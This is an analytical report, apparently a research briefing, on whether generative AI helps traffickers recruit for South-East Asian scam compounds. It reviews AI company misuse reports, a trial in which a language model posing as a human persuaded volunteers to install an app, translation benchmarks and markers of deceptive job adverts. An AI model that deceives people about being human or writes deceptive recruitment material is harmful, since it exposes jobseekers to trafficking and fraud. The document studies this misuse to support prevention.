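Chat is probably the most laborious of the on-screen tasks, because each person who replies needs separate answers. The best evidence of how much labour it takes comes from the scams, not from recruitment. Gressel and colleagues found that in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with fraud targets or built their trust, mostly by following scripts. Recruiting workers involves different conversations, but some of the survivors in Amnesty's research did it from inside the compounds, where they would have had access to the same tools.

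From late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers routinely used it to translate, improve the tone of messages and draft replies from the chat history. Only a minority described trials in which one worker used a model to answer several targets at once, and none reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

The same team tested whether a model could hold such a conversation alone. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. They believed both were human, but one was a language model. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the model.

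The trial was small and the human comparison was weak. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the one the model did. Installing an app is a far smaller decision than moving to another country. The result suggests that a model can be a good conversation partner for a week, but it is poor evidence that a model can persuade someone to move abroad. Insiders said that compounds hand conversations to senior specialists, rather than leave them to AI, when it is time to extract large sums, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. A recruiter might likewise want a person to step in when an applicant hesitates over the plane ticket or a parent rings with questions.

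The insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. A compound that already holds captive recruiters therefore saves little by replacing them, though a small agency that pays wages might save more. The OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process point out, however, that a model could keep a conversation going for months or even years at very little extra cost. Not all recruitment takes that long, since the designer from Beed flew out three days after seeing the advert.

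### Did rare languages protect their speakers?

In *New Frontiers*, the OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process argue that speakers of less common languages were "somewhat protected" from online recruitment because few outsiders knew those languages. They believe AI translation is now removing this protection. They name no language and cite no source, but the reasoning is plausible. Without AI translation, a recruiter who speaks Chinese and English needs help from an Amharic speaker to chat with someone who reads only Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. That helper will want to be paid and might talk to the police.

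If the claim is right, translation must now be good enough to replace that helper. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate 200 English texts through four languages in turn and back into English. Another model then judged whether the meaning had survived. On the chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, 78.5% of the texts passed with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Errors accumulate over the five translations. If each lost the same share of texts, about 95% would survive any single translation. On a chain of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi, 95.5% survived all five.

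Open-weight models have improved quickly. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), scored 2% on the African chain, while the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 scored 60%. Many other open-weight models still scored close to zero, but one working model is enough for a recruiter.

Round-trip translation can hide clumsy or oddly formal Amharic that a reader in Addis Ababa would notice, because these faults can disappear when the text is translated back into English. Informal writing, the usual style of a chat, was also the hardest category. Across all the translation chains, Gemini 3 Flash passed the test on 80% of informal texts, while the average model passed on only 31%.

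Models may understand these languages better than they write them. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 99.2% of maths questions correctly in Swahili and 99.6% in English, after the researchers had fixed errors in the translated questions and the scoring. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that models scored lower on African languages than on those of any other region in a set of language tests, and that translating into African languages was especially difficult. But the strongest models it compared, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, are now old.

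Nepali poses a different difficulty because people often type it in Latin letters, with no standard spelling and with English words mixed in. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) cites a Nepali health chatbot whose users wrote 61% of their queries this way and 23% in the usual Devanagari script. It also cites a study in which a strong model scored 9.5 points lower on Nepali messages in Latin letters. A recruiter's model might therefore write a good advert in Nepali but misread some of the replies.

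The evidence for Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, comes from small models. In *LKValues* (2026), people rated the models' answers to questions about Sri Lankan values. One model with 8 billion parameters scored 1.77 out of 10 as released, and a smaller one scored 5.63 after extra training on local material. Neither would fool many readers, but larger models probably write much better Sinhala.

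Generative AI still translates poorly into some languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) reports that human judges gave translations from English 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 for Hausa, one of West Africa's largest languages, but only 1.0 to 2.2 for Fongbe, which is spoken mainly in Benin. Developers are working to close this gap for legitimate purposes. *AfriNLLB* (2026) offers free, lightweight translation models for ten African languages, including Amharic and Somali. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) presents a system for 1,600 languages. Its largest improvements over earlier systems are in translating into languages with little training data, but most of its translations from Hausa into Central Kanuri received the lowest possible score.

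Even the best translation systems make mistakes in major languages. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples in 109 languages, including a sentence about two male nurses whom leading models referred to as women in Czech. A recruiter can tolerate such mistakes, since odd phrasing from a foreign employer need not alarm anyone.

Generative AI thus translates well enough for recruiters to approach strangers in Swahili, Hausa or Bengali, and probably in Amharic and Nepali. It is much less clear that the language barrier had protected these people before. Compounds wanted people who could write English, and they could recruit an Ethiopian graduate in English. For jobs that needed no English, such as the domestic work in Oman, a local agent already spoke the worker's language. The barrier would have mattered mainly for people who read only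 a less common language and had no agent nearby. IOM's figures on the victims it has helped give nationality but not language, so they cannot show whether more of these people are now being recruited.

The two organisations also argued that the languages captives spoke had begun to matter less to compounds. Gressel and colleagues provide some support for this, having heard of workers using ChatGPT to write to targets in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and other languages. Yet in July 2026 IOM still described many of the people trafficked into scam centres as educated English speakers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Criminal gangs increasingly lure people to work in online scam centres* (2026). Managers may want workers who can check what the model has written, or recruiters may simply find it easiest to advertise in English.

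### Where the bottleneck lies

Faster chat need not increase the number of victims in proportion, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a recruiter's adverts reach 10,000 people and 2% of them reply. The recruiter spends three hours chatting with each of these 200 people. If 5% of them accept the job and half of those who accept travel, the recruiter spends 600 hours and sends five people abroad.

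Suppose a model cuts the chat to half an hour per reply and the applicants stay the same. The same 600 hours then cover 1,200 replies and produce 30 people who are ready to travel, but the network has drivers, border guides and beds for only 12.

| Invented example | Chat by hand | Chat with a model | Chat with a model, 12 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Replies | 200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
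| Hours of chat | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Accept the job | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Ready to travel | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Travel | 5 | 30 | 12 |

The third column of figures applies the limit that the second leaves out, so without it all 30 would travel.

Chat is six times as fast, but the number of victims rises only 2.4 times, from five to 12, because there are only 12 places. The recruiter could fill them with 240 hours of chat, or use all 600 hours to get 30 candidates and pick the 12 most useful.

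Faster chat alone also doesn't recruit more people if the adverts still reach only 10,000. The recruiter answers the same 200 replies in 100 hours, and five people travel as before. Reaching 60,000 takes more advertising or new audiences, which is where translation could matter most. The model also has to be as persuasive as the person it replaces. If the adverts reach 60,000 people but only 1% of those who reply accept, 12 people take the job and six travel, one more than at the start.

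The effect of prevention depends on which stage is the bottleneck. Suppose a warning campaign halves the acceptance rate to 2.5%. When recruiters chat by hand, the expected number of travellers falls from five to two or three. When they use the model, 15 people are still ready to travel, enough to fill all 12 places. A place would stay empty only if the campaign pushed acceptance below 2%. If police instead break up half of the transport network, the number of travellers falls from 12 to six when recruiters use the model, but stays at five when they chat by hand.

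Real transport limits are less rigid than this. Some applicants buy their own plane tickets, so the network needs only a car at the other end. Others need a chain of helpers, as did most of Amnesty's interviewees, who crossed into Cambodia unofficially. Daily Pakistan's *Alert for Pakistani Job Seekers over High-Paying vacancies and Easy Visa Offers* reports a government warning about recruiters who change the job or destination once the applicant is at the airport, which also requires people there. But a compound paid $4,500 for one 19-year-old, and at such prices a network with 30 willing travellers has good reason to hire more drivers, so arresting the current ones may only delay it.

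Falling demand for workers could also limit recruitment. The OSCE and the Regional Support Office of the Bali Process think AI may eventually carry out the scams that trafficked workers now run, and so reduce trafficking into scam compounds. This seems some way off while captive workers cost less than an AI model.

A fraudster who only wants deposits isn't limited by transport. If everyone who accepts the fake job pays a fee, faster chat raises the number of victims from ten to 60. In this case, the warning campaign that left all 12 places full would spare 30 people.

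## Are traffickers using generative AI to recruit, and with what effect?

Some traffickers are almost certainly using generative AI to recruit. In 2026 OpenAI found people in Cambodia using ChatGPT to make job adverts. People using the same network of accounts kept records of workers' debts and discussed escape attempts. Nobody has shown how many people answered those adverts, or whether AI has made trafficking more common.

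To prove that generative AI led a particular person into trafficking, an investigator would need evidence that a model wrote the offer, that the person accepted it and that the job was exploitative. AI companies may hold evidence of the first, while survivors and the police hold evidence of the other two. None of the sources below has all three for even one victim, so the weight of each depends on how much of its evidence is first-hand.

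### The Poipet accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned earlier that year. The users were very likely in Cambodia, and probably in or near Poipet, a city on the Thai border where journalists have repeatedly reported scam compounds. They posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They used ChatGPT to translate their messages and produce pictures of forged documents, including passports.

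Some users also made social media adverts with AI-generated pictures for "chatter" jobs in Poipet. The adverts promised flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. Others used ChatGPT for what looks like personnel work. They recorded employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments, and translated discussions about visa overstays and recruitment incentives. Some conversations were about apparent detention, attempts to escape, and whether people could be prosecuted for scams that traffickers had forced them to run.

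Under the Palermo definition, the act of recruitment is fairly clear here, and the fines, debts and talk of detention point towards a purpose of exploitation. The means is harder to establish because the adverts named the city and nearly named the work, so a reader who knew Poipet's reputation might have guessed what the job involved. The adverts would still be deceptive if they hid that workers would be locked in, or if the debts in the records included the cost of the promised flights. Amnesty's interviewees described being charged for promised flights, but OpenAI does not say what the Poipet debts were for.

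OpenAI says it cannot independently determine the circumstances of everyone involved, even from the conversations about detention. The network may have included managers, willing scammers and captives. The messages about escape could have come from a manager asking how to prevent one, or from a captive trying to find out whether going to the police would mean prison.

The company also does not say how many accounts, adverts or recruits were involved. It estimates from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of scam targets, but gives no estimate for jobseekers. The case is the strongest available because job adverts and signs of coercion appear in the same network. It shows that people connected to a probable compound found AI useful for advertising jobs, though they might have filled as many places without it.

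### Fake jobs with no sign of trafficking

Three cases from 2025 involve fake jobs, but there is no evidence that the fraudsters meant to exploit anyone's labour. These cases are weaker evidence on trafficking, but they give more detail on how the fraudsters used AI.

Two of them are task scams, whose victims have to pay to withdraw their supposed earnings. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes a group, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT mainly to translate short messages between Urdu and English. The scammers played two characters. A "recruiter" advertised well-paid remote work, and a "mentor" then trained each applicant to write five-star reviews for what seemed to be luxury brands. The scammers produced more messages as the mentor than as the recruiter. They also occasionally used ChatGPT to proofread websites that imitated the brands.

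The translations did not make the scammers especially persuasive. Many targets were highly sceptical, and in some messages the mentor asked why a target had stopped replying. OpenAI concludes that the success rate was probably low, although some people seem to have paid. It also says it cannot verify what happens outside its own tools.

The second group, also probably in Cambodia, worked in more languages. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025), the group used ChatGPT to write recruitment messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole. The offers were far above market rates. One was more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand. The scammers texted apparently random British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator.

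The group used ChatGPT mostly for two-way translation. A user would paste in a message from a target, read it in Chinese, write a reply in Chinese and have ChatGPT translate it into the target's language. The routine introductions on WhatsApp and Telegram, which could go to everybody unchanged, did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. This fits the expectation that AI saves more labour in the chat than in the first approach. The group is also a real example of something the OSCE and the Bali Process had only predicted, because its Chinese speakers held conversations in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, with no obvious need for a Rwandan accomplice. However, the group sought joining fees and deposits. Some targets demanded refunds, while others defended the supposed employers on social media.

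The third case comes from *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It describes a fraudster who posed as a hiring manager at real companies to obtain personal information from jobseekers, mainly in Eastern Europe. The fraudster used Claude to write interview questions and to make clumsy English read like a native speaker's, so the help was with the supposed employer's language rather than the jobseekers'. Anthropic banned the account and did not confirm that the fraud had succeeded against anyone.

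A trafficker could use a polished letter or a set of interview questions in the same way, but the cases provide little evidence on whether such help is enough to get someone to travel abroad. A person can lose a deposit to a task scam in an afternoon without telling anyone. Recruitment for a job abroad takes longer, so relatives have several days to object, and often somebody has to meet the worker on arrival.

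### What INTERPOL and the UN have published

Police and UN officials go further than the AI companies and say that traffickers use AI to recruit. They have published few details.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, wrote in its June 2025 *Crime Trend Update* (2025) that criminals had "reportedly" used AI to generate convincing fake job adverts that attracted trafficking victims. The update's short paragraph on AI gave no cases or figures to support this. INTERPOL's press release (2025) omitted "reportedly" and presented the claim as established, which made the evidence seem firmer than it was.

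The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims*, a Bloomberg story from February 2026, quotes Stephanie Baroud, an analyst in INTERPOL's human trafficking unit, as saying that investigators used to notice mistakes in fraudulent job adverts, but anyone can now generate a realistic one within seconds. She repeated the point in December in The National's *How scam centres snare workers from around world to target victims* (2026), saying that real and false adverts were becoming harder to tell apart.

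Baroud has seen many of these adverts, so her impression deserves some weight. But both articles rely on her, and neither reports how many adverts INTERPOL examined or how it established that AI had written them. A well-written advert could also be the work of a fluent recruiter, or be copied from a genuine vacancy with the phone number changed. Since vague adverts had already deceived the survivors Amnesty interviewed, better writing may do more to hinder investigators than to persuade applicants.

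UNODC released a threat assessment for South-East Asia in July 2026. According to Associated Press' *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (2026), it describes criminals using generative AI to produce phishing messages and deepfake calls, and AI translation to target scam victims in many languages at once. McPherson, reporting for Reuters, and Koroleva (2026), in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*, describe UNODC's findings on recruitment adverts, but neither mentions AI in connection with them.

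At the end of November, UNODC published its *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons 2026*. The Straits Times' *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026) states that criminal networks increasingly use AI and deepfakes to recruit and manipulate victims. *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026), a UN News article reprinted by Global Issues, also opens with AI, but it then lists social media, dating apps, online games and encrypted messaging, all of which traffickers could use before ChatGPT existed. It gives no figure for AI. In these announcements, "technology" often covers both Facebook pages and language models, so readers can easily mistake growth in online recruitment for growth in AI recruitment.

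Police forces may well have better evidence that they cannot publish while cases are open.

### Why so little is visible

An AI company can examine only what its own users type, and it may not recognise recruitment by traffickers without help. A request for a job advert with free accommodation looks harmless on its own. OpenAI began the Poipet investigation after a lead from WhatsApp and the Urdu one after a tip from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. In the six-language case, one of the scammers' texts happened to reach an OpenAI employee.

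Recruiters who use an open-weight model leave its developer no record, so the developer cannot ban them or write a case study about them. Nobody can infer the number of these recruiters from the published cases. If bans at OpenAI and Anthropic push criminals towards open-weight models, published cases could become rarer while the practice spreads. The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic picked examples that clearly illustrated emerging trends, which is a sensible way to warn people, but they can't be used to estimate how common a practice is.

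A social media platform can see an advert and the account that posted it, but usually cannot tell what software wrote it. Most survivors cannot tell either, unless they worked in a compound's recruitment team. Researchers could ask survivors from those teams the questions that Gressel and colleagues asked about romance scams.

Seized devices might be the best source of evidence. In early 2024, police in an INTERPOL operation dismantled a scam centre in Namibia whose operators had forced 88 young people to run scams. Police seized 163 computers and 350 mobile phones and shared the data with INTERPOL for analysis. A recruiter's phone could contain the prompts, the advert, the chat and the plane ticket of someone police found in the building. If the recruiter had run an open-weight model on one of the computers, traces might remain there even though the developer would have no record of its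 use.

### More nationalities, with several possible causes

Without direct evidence of effect, the next best test is whether the people in scam compounds have changed since good language models became available. If AI translation let recruiters reach new populations, compounds should contain more nationalities and more people who read only less common languages. They might also contain more people from skilled professions, if AI helps recruiters write for professions they don't know.

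The number of nationalities has grown. The counts below come from INTERPOL, The National, McPherson, The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025), Professional Security's *Interpol on 'scam centres'* and The Brussels Times' *EU, UN raise alarm as human trafficking fuels $37b cyber scam profits*.

| Date | Counted by | Countries of origin | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | INTERPOL | about 18 (calculated from a fivefold rise to 90) | The National |
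| March 2025 | INTERPOL | 66 | INTERPOL |
| April 2025 | UNODC | up to 56 | The Star |
| Late 2025 | UNODC and the EU | nearly 80 | The Brussels Times |
| March 2026 | INTERPOL | nearly 80 | Professional Security |
| July 2026 | UNODC | at least 80 | McPherson |
| December 2026 | INTERPOL | 90 | The National |

The National also says that the list has grown by 26 countries since March 2026. This can't be right if INTERPOL counted nearly 80 that month. The writer may have meant March 2025, when the count was 66.

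By INTERPOL's figures, the list of victims' home countries grew by more than 20 a year up to March 2025 and by about 14 a year afterwards, although language models improved greatly in the second period. Growth could have slowed even if AI widened recruitment, because fewer countries were left to add. The count is therefore a poor measure of AI's influence. It also gives one Norwegian in a compound the same weight as a thousand Ethiopians, and it can never fall. Raids add countries too, because police learn the nationalities of the people they release.

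Broader trafficking data are equally hard to interpret. Global Issues reports that the share of detected victims whom traffickers had moved between world regions rose from 21% in 2022 to 25% in 2024, while the total number of detected victims stayed about the same. Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026), which reprints UNODC's press release, adds that forced criminality accounted for 8% of detected victims in 2024. Longer journeys are consistent with recruiters reaching further afield, but the figures cover every kind of trafficking, depend on whom the authorities find, and end before most of the AI cases described above.

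UNODC's July assessment, as quoted in Eastleigh Voice's *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven*, found compounds advertising for people with German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English skills. UNODC interprets this as an attempt to recruit in Europe and North America. Current AI models write all nine languages well, but compounds would have little reason to advertise for people with these skills if AI translation had made human speakers unnecessary.

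Baroud told The National that as the scams expand into new countries, the operators have to traffic more people who can target their own compatriots, because a dialect or a few familiar words help to win a stranger's trust. Sasha Jesperson, a researcher on organised crime, says the networks first recruited Filipinos, whose English was useful against North American and British targets, and then drew on a much wider range of nationalities. On this account, recruiters approach Egyptians because their employers want to defraud Egyptians, and the search for new markets would have widened recruitment even without AI-written adverts.

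Crackdowns are another rival explanation. In April 2025, UNODC said Asian crime groups were expanding abroad partly because the industry was growing and partly to protect themselves against more disruption at home, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*. By July 2026, gangs were moving from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa, McPherson reports. Others stayed nearby but became less visible. A UNODC analyst told Associated Press that authorities had destroyed the big sites but stopped none of the operations, which had moved into villas and other properties.

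A new centre in West Africa will probably employ some West Africans, who add to INTERPOL's worldwide count. Relocation is a weaker explanation for UNODC's figure of at least 80, because it covers people found in compounds in South-East Asia.

The effects of crackdowns and AI can also combine. INTERPOL officials told The Star that AI helps operators switch quickly to new targets and locations. A gang that loses its building in a raid can start again sooner and at lower cost if AI lets it produce adverts and scam messages for another country in a morning.

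Changes in recruits' education are even harder to establish. IOM described recruits as educated English speakers, which UN News also reported, but the description covers a single year, with no earlier group for comparison. INTERPOL's 2025 update gives the age and sex of suspected traffickers but not their victims' education.

Better records could help distinguish between some of these explanations. Machine translation became good at different times in different languages. If it widened recruitment, then people who read only Amharic, for example, should have started to appear in compounds after models could write good Amharic, and most should have met their recruiter online. If they were already arriving before then, or were recruited through a neighbour, AI translation probably played little part. Organisations that help survivors would need to record which languages each person reads and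 who first contacted them, as well as their nationality.

### Will scam compounds need more captives or fewer?

AI could affect both the supply of trafficked workers and the demand for them. One prediction is that cheaper adverts and translation will give scam compounds a larger pool of recruits, and so increase trafficking. The opposite prediction is that models will write the scam messages that captives now write, giving compound operators less reason to traffic people.

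Neal Jetton, who leads INTERPOL's cybercrime directorate, expects AI to eventually replace some trafficked workers. He told The Star that moving people across borders and bribing officials takes a lot of work, and that operators could use AI to bring in fewer people and make each more productive. He expects them to need fewer "worker bees", but they would still need recruiters, engineers, people to handle the money and coordinators for the money mules, who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. In February 2026, however, he had seen no reduction in the number of people trafficked into South-East Asia.

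The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed thought captives were still cheaper than AI, and a rough calculation suggests why. UNODC found that compound operators increasingly use specialised trafficking networks to find workers, and Global Issues gives the documented price as $500 to $7,000 per person. The compounds seem to pay this, so it is separate from any recruitment fee charged to the worker. Spread over two years of forced work, the price is about $21 to $292 a month. The compound also pays for food, beds and guards, but it recovers some of this from the captives. The Pioneer's *Amrita university finds AI is accelerating online scams, trafficking networks* (2026) reports a survivor saying that workers had to pay even for breathing the sea air.

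Those interviews began in late 2024, and models have become cheaper since. Trafficking may also have become more expensive if raids have made routes riskier. Compounds could therefore start replacing trafficked workers with AI, though probably not in every job at once. Text chat is the easiest to automate. The National reports that scammers on video calls use deepfake software to change their appearance while a real person does the talking, so a compound could stop using typists and still want people with the right accent.

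Automation need not shrink the workforce, even in text chat. Gressel and colleagues described a Myanmar division of 300 people, about 261 of whom made first contact or built trust. If a model let each of them handle three times as many targets, managers could reach the same number of targets with about 87 chat workers and cut the division to about 126 people. Or they could keep all 261, pursue three times as many targets and perhaps hire more people to collect the money. Managers would prefer the larger operation as long as there were enough new targets to make it profitable.

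Scammers seem to be finding new targets. According to McPherson, UNODC put scam losses in 2025 at $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion for an area that includes Australia and New Zealand as well as East and South-East Asia. Its estimate for East and South-East Asia in 2023, which The Pioneer cites, was $18 billion to $37 billion. The later estimate covers a larger area and may use a different method, so growth probably explains only part of the difference.

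Reports since February 2026 give no sign that demand for captives has started to fall. In July UNODC said scam operators were increasingly looking for recruits outside Asia, and IOM's briefing that month said trafficking into the centres was surging. In December Baroud told The National that operators were still widening their trafficking. McPherson reports that in its July assessment UNODC also expected criminals to adopt agentic AI systems, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to find and manipulate victims.

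However, none of these officials published a count of new arrivals. Fewer captives at each site could go unnoticed for a long time if the number of sites were growing, especially now that many sites are in ordinary villas.

The price that compounds pay for a recruit might show a change sooner. If AI makes willing applicants easier to find, the price should fall while the number of people trafficked rises. If AI replaces workers in the compounds, both should fall. Arrests of drivers and border guides would raise the price and reduce the number trafficked. The published range of $500 to $7,000 is undated, so it can't yet be used to tell which of these is happening. Investigators who find a compound's accounts could record what it paid for each person and when.

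## Which features separate deceptive offers from lawful recruitment abroad?

Someone reading a job advert cannot tell what software produced it or who is paying the recruiter, so they can only examine the offer. Police, charities and governments therefore publish lists of markers, which are features they expect to find more often in deceptive offers than in lawful ones. A marker helps only if it is in fact more common in deceptive offers. Many traffickers promise free housing, for example, but so do many honest farms and hotels that hire from abroad.

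Deceptive offers can differ from lawful ones in the quality of the writing, the content of the offer, how the recruiter hires, or claims that the applicant can check with someone else. Generative AI can correct the writing and fill gaps in the content within seconds, but it cannot get a government to issue a work permit for a job that does not exist.

### When almost every advert has a warning sign

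*Spotting the signs of trafficking recruitment online* (Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg, 2020) checked 430 online job adverts for ten common indicators of labour trafficking. The sample included every advert that recruitment agencies had placed on a large Lithuanian site for work abroad over six days in July 2018, excluding duplicates. More than four in five of the jobs were in the Netherlands, Britain or Germany, and many were in food production, packaging or hospitality. A native Lithuanian speaker checked each advert.

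Most of the indicators came from a UNODC list, but of the 59 on that list that could apply to labour trafficking, the researchers could judge only seven from an advert. The rest, such as violence, become visible only once exploitation has begun. Pradhan and Shehory (2026), in *Online labor trafficking and machine learning*, argue that any collection of adverts will have this problem, because coercion, debt bondage and the confiscation of documents happen after recruitment, and a deceptive advert has to look lawful to attract anyone. If they are right, the signs in adverts will remain weak evidence even with better data.

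Of the 430 adverts, 423 (98.4%) contained at least one indicator, and the median was three. The most common by far was accommodation, which 95.1% of the adverts offered. People who move abroad for manual work need somewhere to stay, so an offer of accommodation is little reason for suspicion. It is also too common to help much in identifying deceptive adverts. Even if every deceptive advert offered accommodation, the offer would be only 1.05 times as common among them as among the adverts on this site (100% against 95.1%).

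A checklist that required only one indicator would flag 423 of these adverts. Requiring at least five would flag 65, which investigators might be able to look into. But the researchers did not know what had happened to the workers, so they could not tell whether those 65 jobs were worse than the others. Other things being equal, adverts for food production also had 22% more indicators and adverts for hospitality 29% fewer. A fixed threshold would therefore flag food factories more often than hotels, even if the factories treated their workers no worse.

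Some of the ten indicators deserve more weight than others, as Pradhan and Shehory also recommend. Apparently, 87 adverts offered less than the destination country's minimum wage, and 69 described working hours above the legal limit. Both suggest a breach of labour law, unlike an offer of free housing. But an agency that openly advertises illegally low pay is not deceiving anyone about it. A dishonest recruiter has more reason to promise too much, and the study did not look for implausibly high pay.

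### Spelling, grammar and vocabulary

Bad writing is probably the best-known sign of a fake job advert. A company with a personnel department usually checks its adverts, but a trafficker writing in a second language may not. INTERPOL's analyst finds that visible mistakes are already disappearing, so it matters how well they ever distinguished fake adverts from real ones.

Moyo, Gunes and Jirotka's *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* (2024) describes how professional investigators use this sign and others. The researchers worked with an anti-trafficking organisation in one African country. They do not name the organisation, the country or the social media platform, because traffickers might change their methods in response. The lead researcher watched 14 job groups on the platform for two months without posting, and reported 40 suspicious posts to the organisation. The largest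 group had 143,000 members. The researcher also spent eight days observing the organisation's staff, interviewed five of them and examined 15 cases the organisation had verified.

Informal writing, one of five themes in the suspicious adverts, included spelling and grammar mistakes, a casual tone, emojis and misleading links. The adverts also tried to attract as many people as possible, promised generous packages, repeated details from earlier trafficking cases and asked applicants for personal information in the comments. The accounts behind them often had few connections, no photograph of the owner and only job adverts in their history.

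This is good evidence of what experienced investigators find suspicious, but weaker evidence that the features distinguish deceptive adverts from lawful ones, because the researcher learned the organisation's indicators before choosing the 40 posts and had no matching sample of lawful adverts. Because the organisation tries to step in before anyone travels, "verified" means only that senior staff agreed on the evidence.

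*Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares deceptive adverts with lawful ones. Charities in Britain, Nepal and Bangladesh supplied 164 adverts that had led people into forced labour, according to the charities' case records. The other 300 adverts came from employers whom the charities' experts had vetted. Grammar mistakes were significantly more common in the deceptive adverts, but spelling mistakes were not. The deceptive adverts also used simpler vocabulary. The largest difference was in the Coleman–Liau index, which estimates how hard a text is to read from the length of its words and sentences.

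Employer size may explain part of this difference. The charities chose reputable, lawful employers, which probably favours companies that can afford a copywriter. The owners of a family-run guesthouse may write adverts as simple as a trafficker's. Siraj and colleagues warn that their method could wrongly flag small businesses, charities and employers in poorer countries for this reason.

Siraj and colleagues explain their results with signalling theory, a branch of economics about how people judge what they cannot observe. A signal is informative when an honest sender can produce it more easily than a dishonest one. Correct spelling reveals little because anyone can run a spelling checker. The researchers expected a professional vocabulary to be harder to fake, because it takes education or a paid writer. That was reasonable for most of the period when the charities collected the adverts,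 from April 2022 to April 2024. Anyone can now get that vocabulary from a language model, which the researchers call a genuine threat to their strongest marker.

Honest employers can use the same software, so the writing in lawful adverts should improve too. If traffickers adopt it faster than small hotels and farms do, clumsy writing could become more common in lawful offers than in deceptive ones.

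### Pay, duties and the employer's name

Pay far above what the qualifications justify is a more sensible marker than spelling, because a recruiter with no real job to offer has to persuade people to leave home and can promise more money at no cost. But lawful work abroad also pays far more than work at home, which is why people migrate. Applicants therefore need to compare the offer with normal pay for the same job in the destination country, which few of them know. The investigators in Moyo and colleagues' study look up normal pay, and their manager expects them to keep up with wages in different industries.

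Dishonest recruiters can also promise ordinary pay. In August 2026, Borbon's *Fake Europe jobs* reported an alleged scam involving 1,700 Filipinos and jobs in Poland, Lithuania and the Czech Republic. The promised salaries of up to 90,000 pesos (about $1,500) a month are believable for ordinary work in those countries. A language model makes it easier to choose a believable figure, so checking for implausibly high pay will probably catch mainly careless recruiters.

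Words about money, as distinct from high pay itself, are a poor guide to whether an offer is deceptive. Figures from Siraj and colleagues show that urgency is also a poor guide.

| What the advert mentions | Deceptive adverts (164) | Lawful adverts (300) | Deceptive share divided by lawful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa or sponsorship | 48.8% | 3.7% | 13.2 |
| Work permit | 28.7% | 0.0% | undefined |
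| WhatsApp | 24.4% | 7.0% | 3.5 |
| Money | 47.6% | 68.0% | 0.7 |
| Urgency | 27.4% | 38.0% | 0.7 |

A number below 1 means that the feature was more common in lawful adverts. Honest employers evidently want to fill vacancies quickly and often mention wages. The belief that urgency signals deception is so familiar that the researchers filled their invented example of a deceptive advert with urgent language.

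The striking figures for visas and work permits may have little to do with deception. Siraj and colleagues explain that the deceptive adverts were for jobs abroad, where a recruiter has to mention visas, while lawful employers advertising jobs at home almost never do. (Elsewhere they describe the two samples as covering similar migration routes, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.) On a website for work abroad, a filter for the word "visa" would flag honest and dishonest agencies alike.

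Vague duties are suspicious because a fraudster advertising a cleaning job at a hotel that does not exist has no real duties to describe, and because a vague job suits more applicants. Zhou, Peng and Ferrara's *Tracing the Unseen* (2024), a study of more than 250,000 adverts on Chinese-language sites in the United States, treats very short, vague descriptions as a possible sign of risk, but it had no confirmed trafficking cases to test this against. Many ordinary adverts are also vague. On the Lithuanian site, 51.4% did not give the type of contract, and 37.7% did not say whether applicants needed experience. Since a language model can produce a detailed list of duties for almost any job, vagueness will probably lose much of any value it has as a warning sign.

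Applicants cannot look up an employer that an advert does not name. Lawful agencies may also leave out the name, for example to stop applicants from contacting their client directly. Moyo and colleagues provide no evidence on whether a missing name indicates fraud, because the investigation covered only adverts that named a company. They found that a famous name can also be suspicious, since large companies seldom recruit in social media groups. They also distrust adverts for hundreds of workers or for more than three different roles, but a new hotel may need that many workers and roles.

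AI can easily invent a company name, but when an advert names a company, the applicant can ask whether that company exists and whether it placed the advert. Asking this is more useful than knowing that a name is missing.

### Contact, interviews and money

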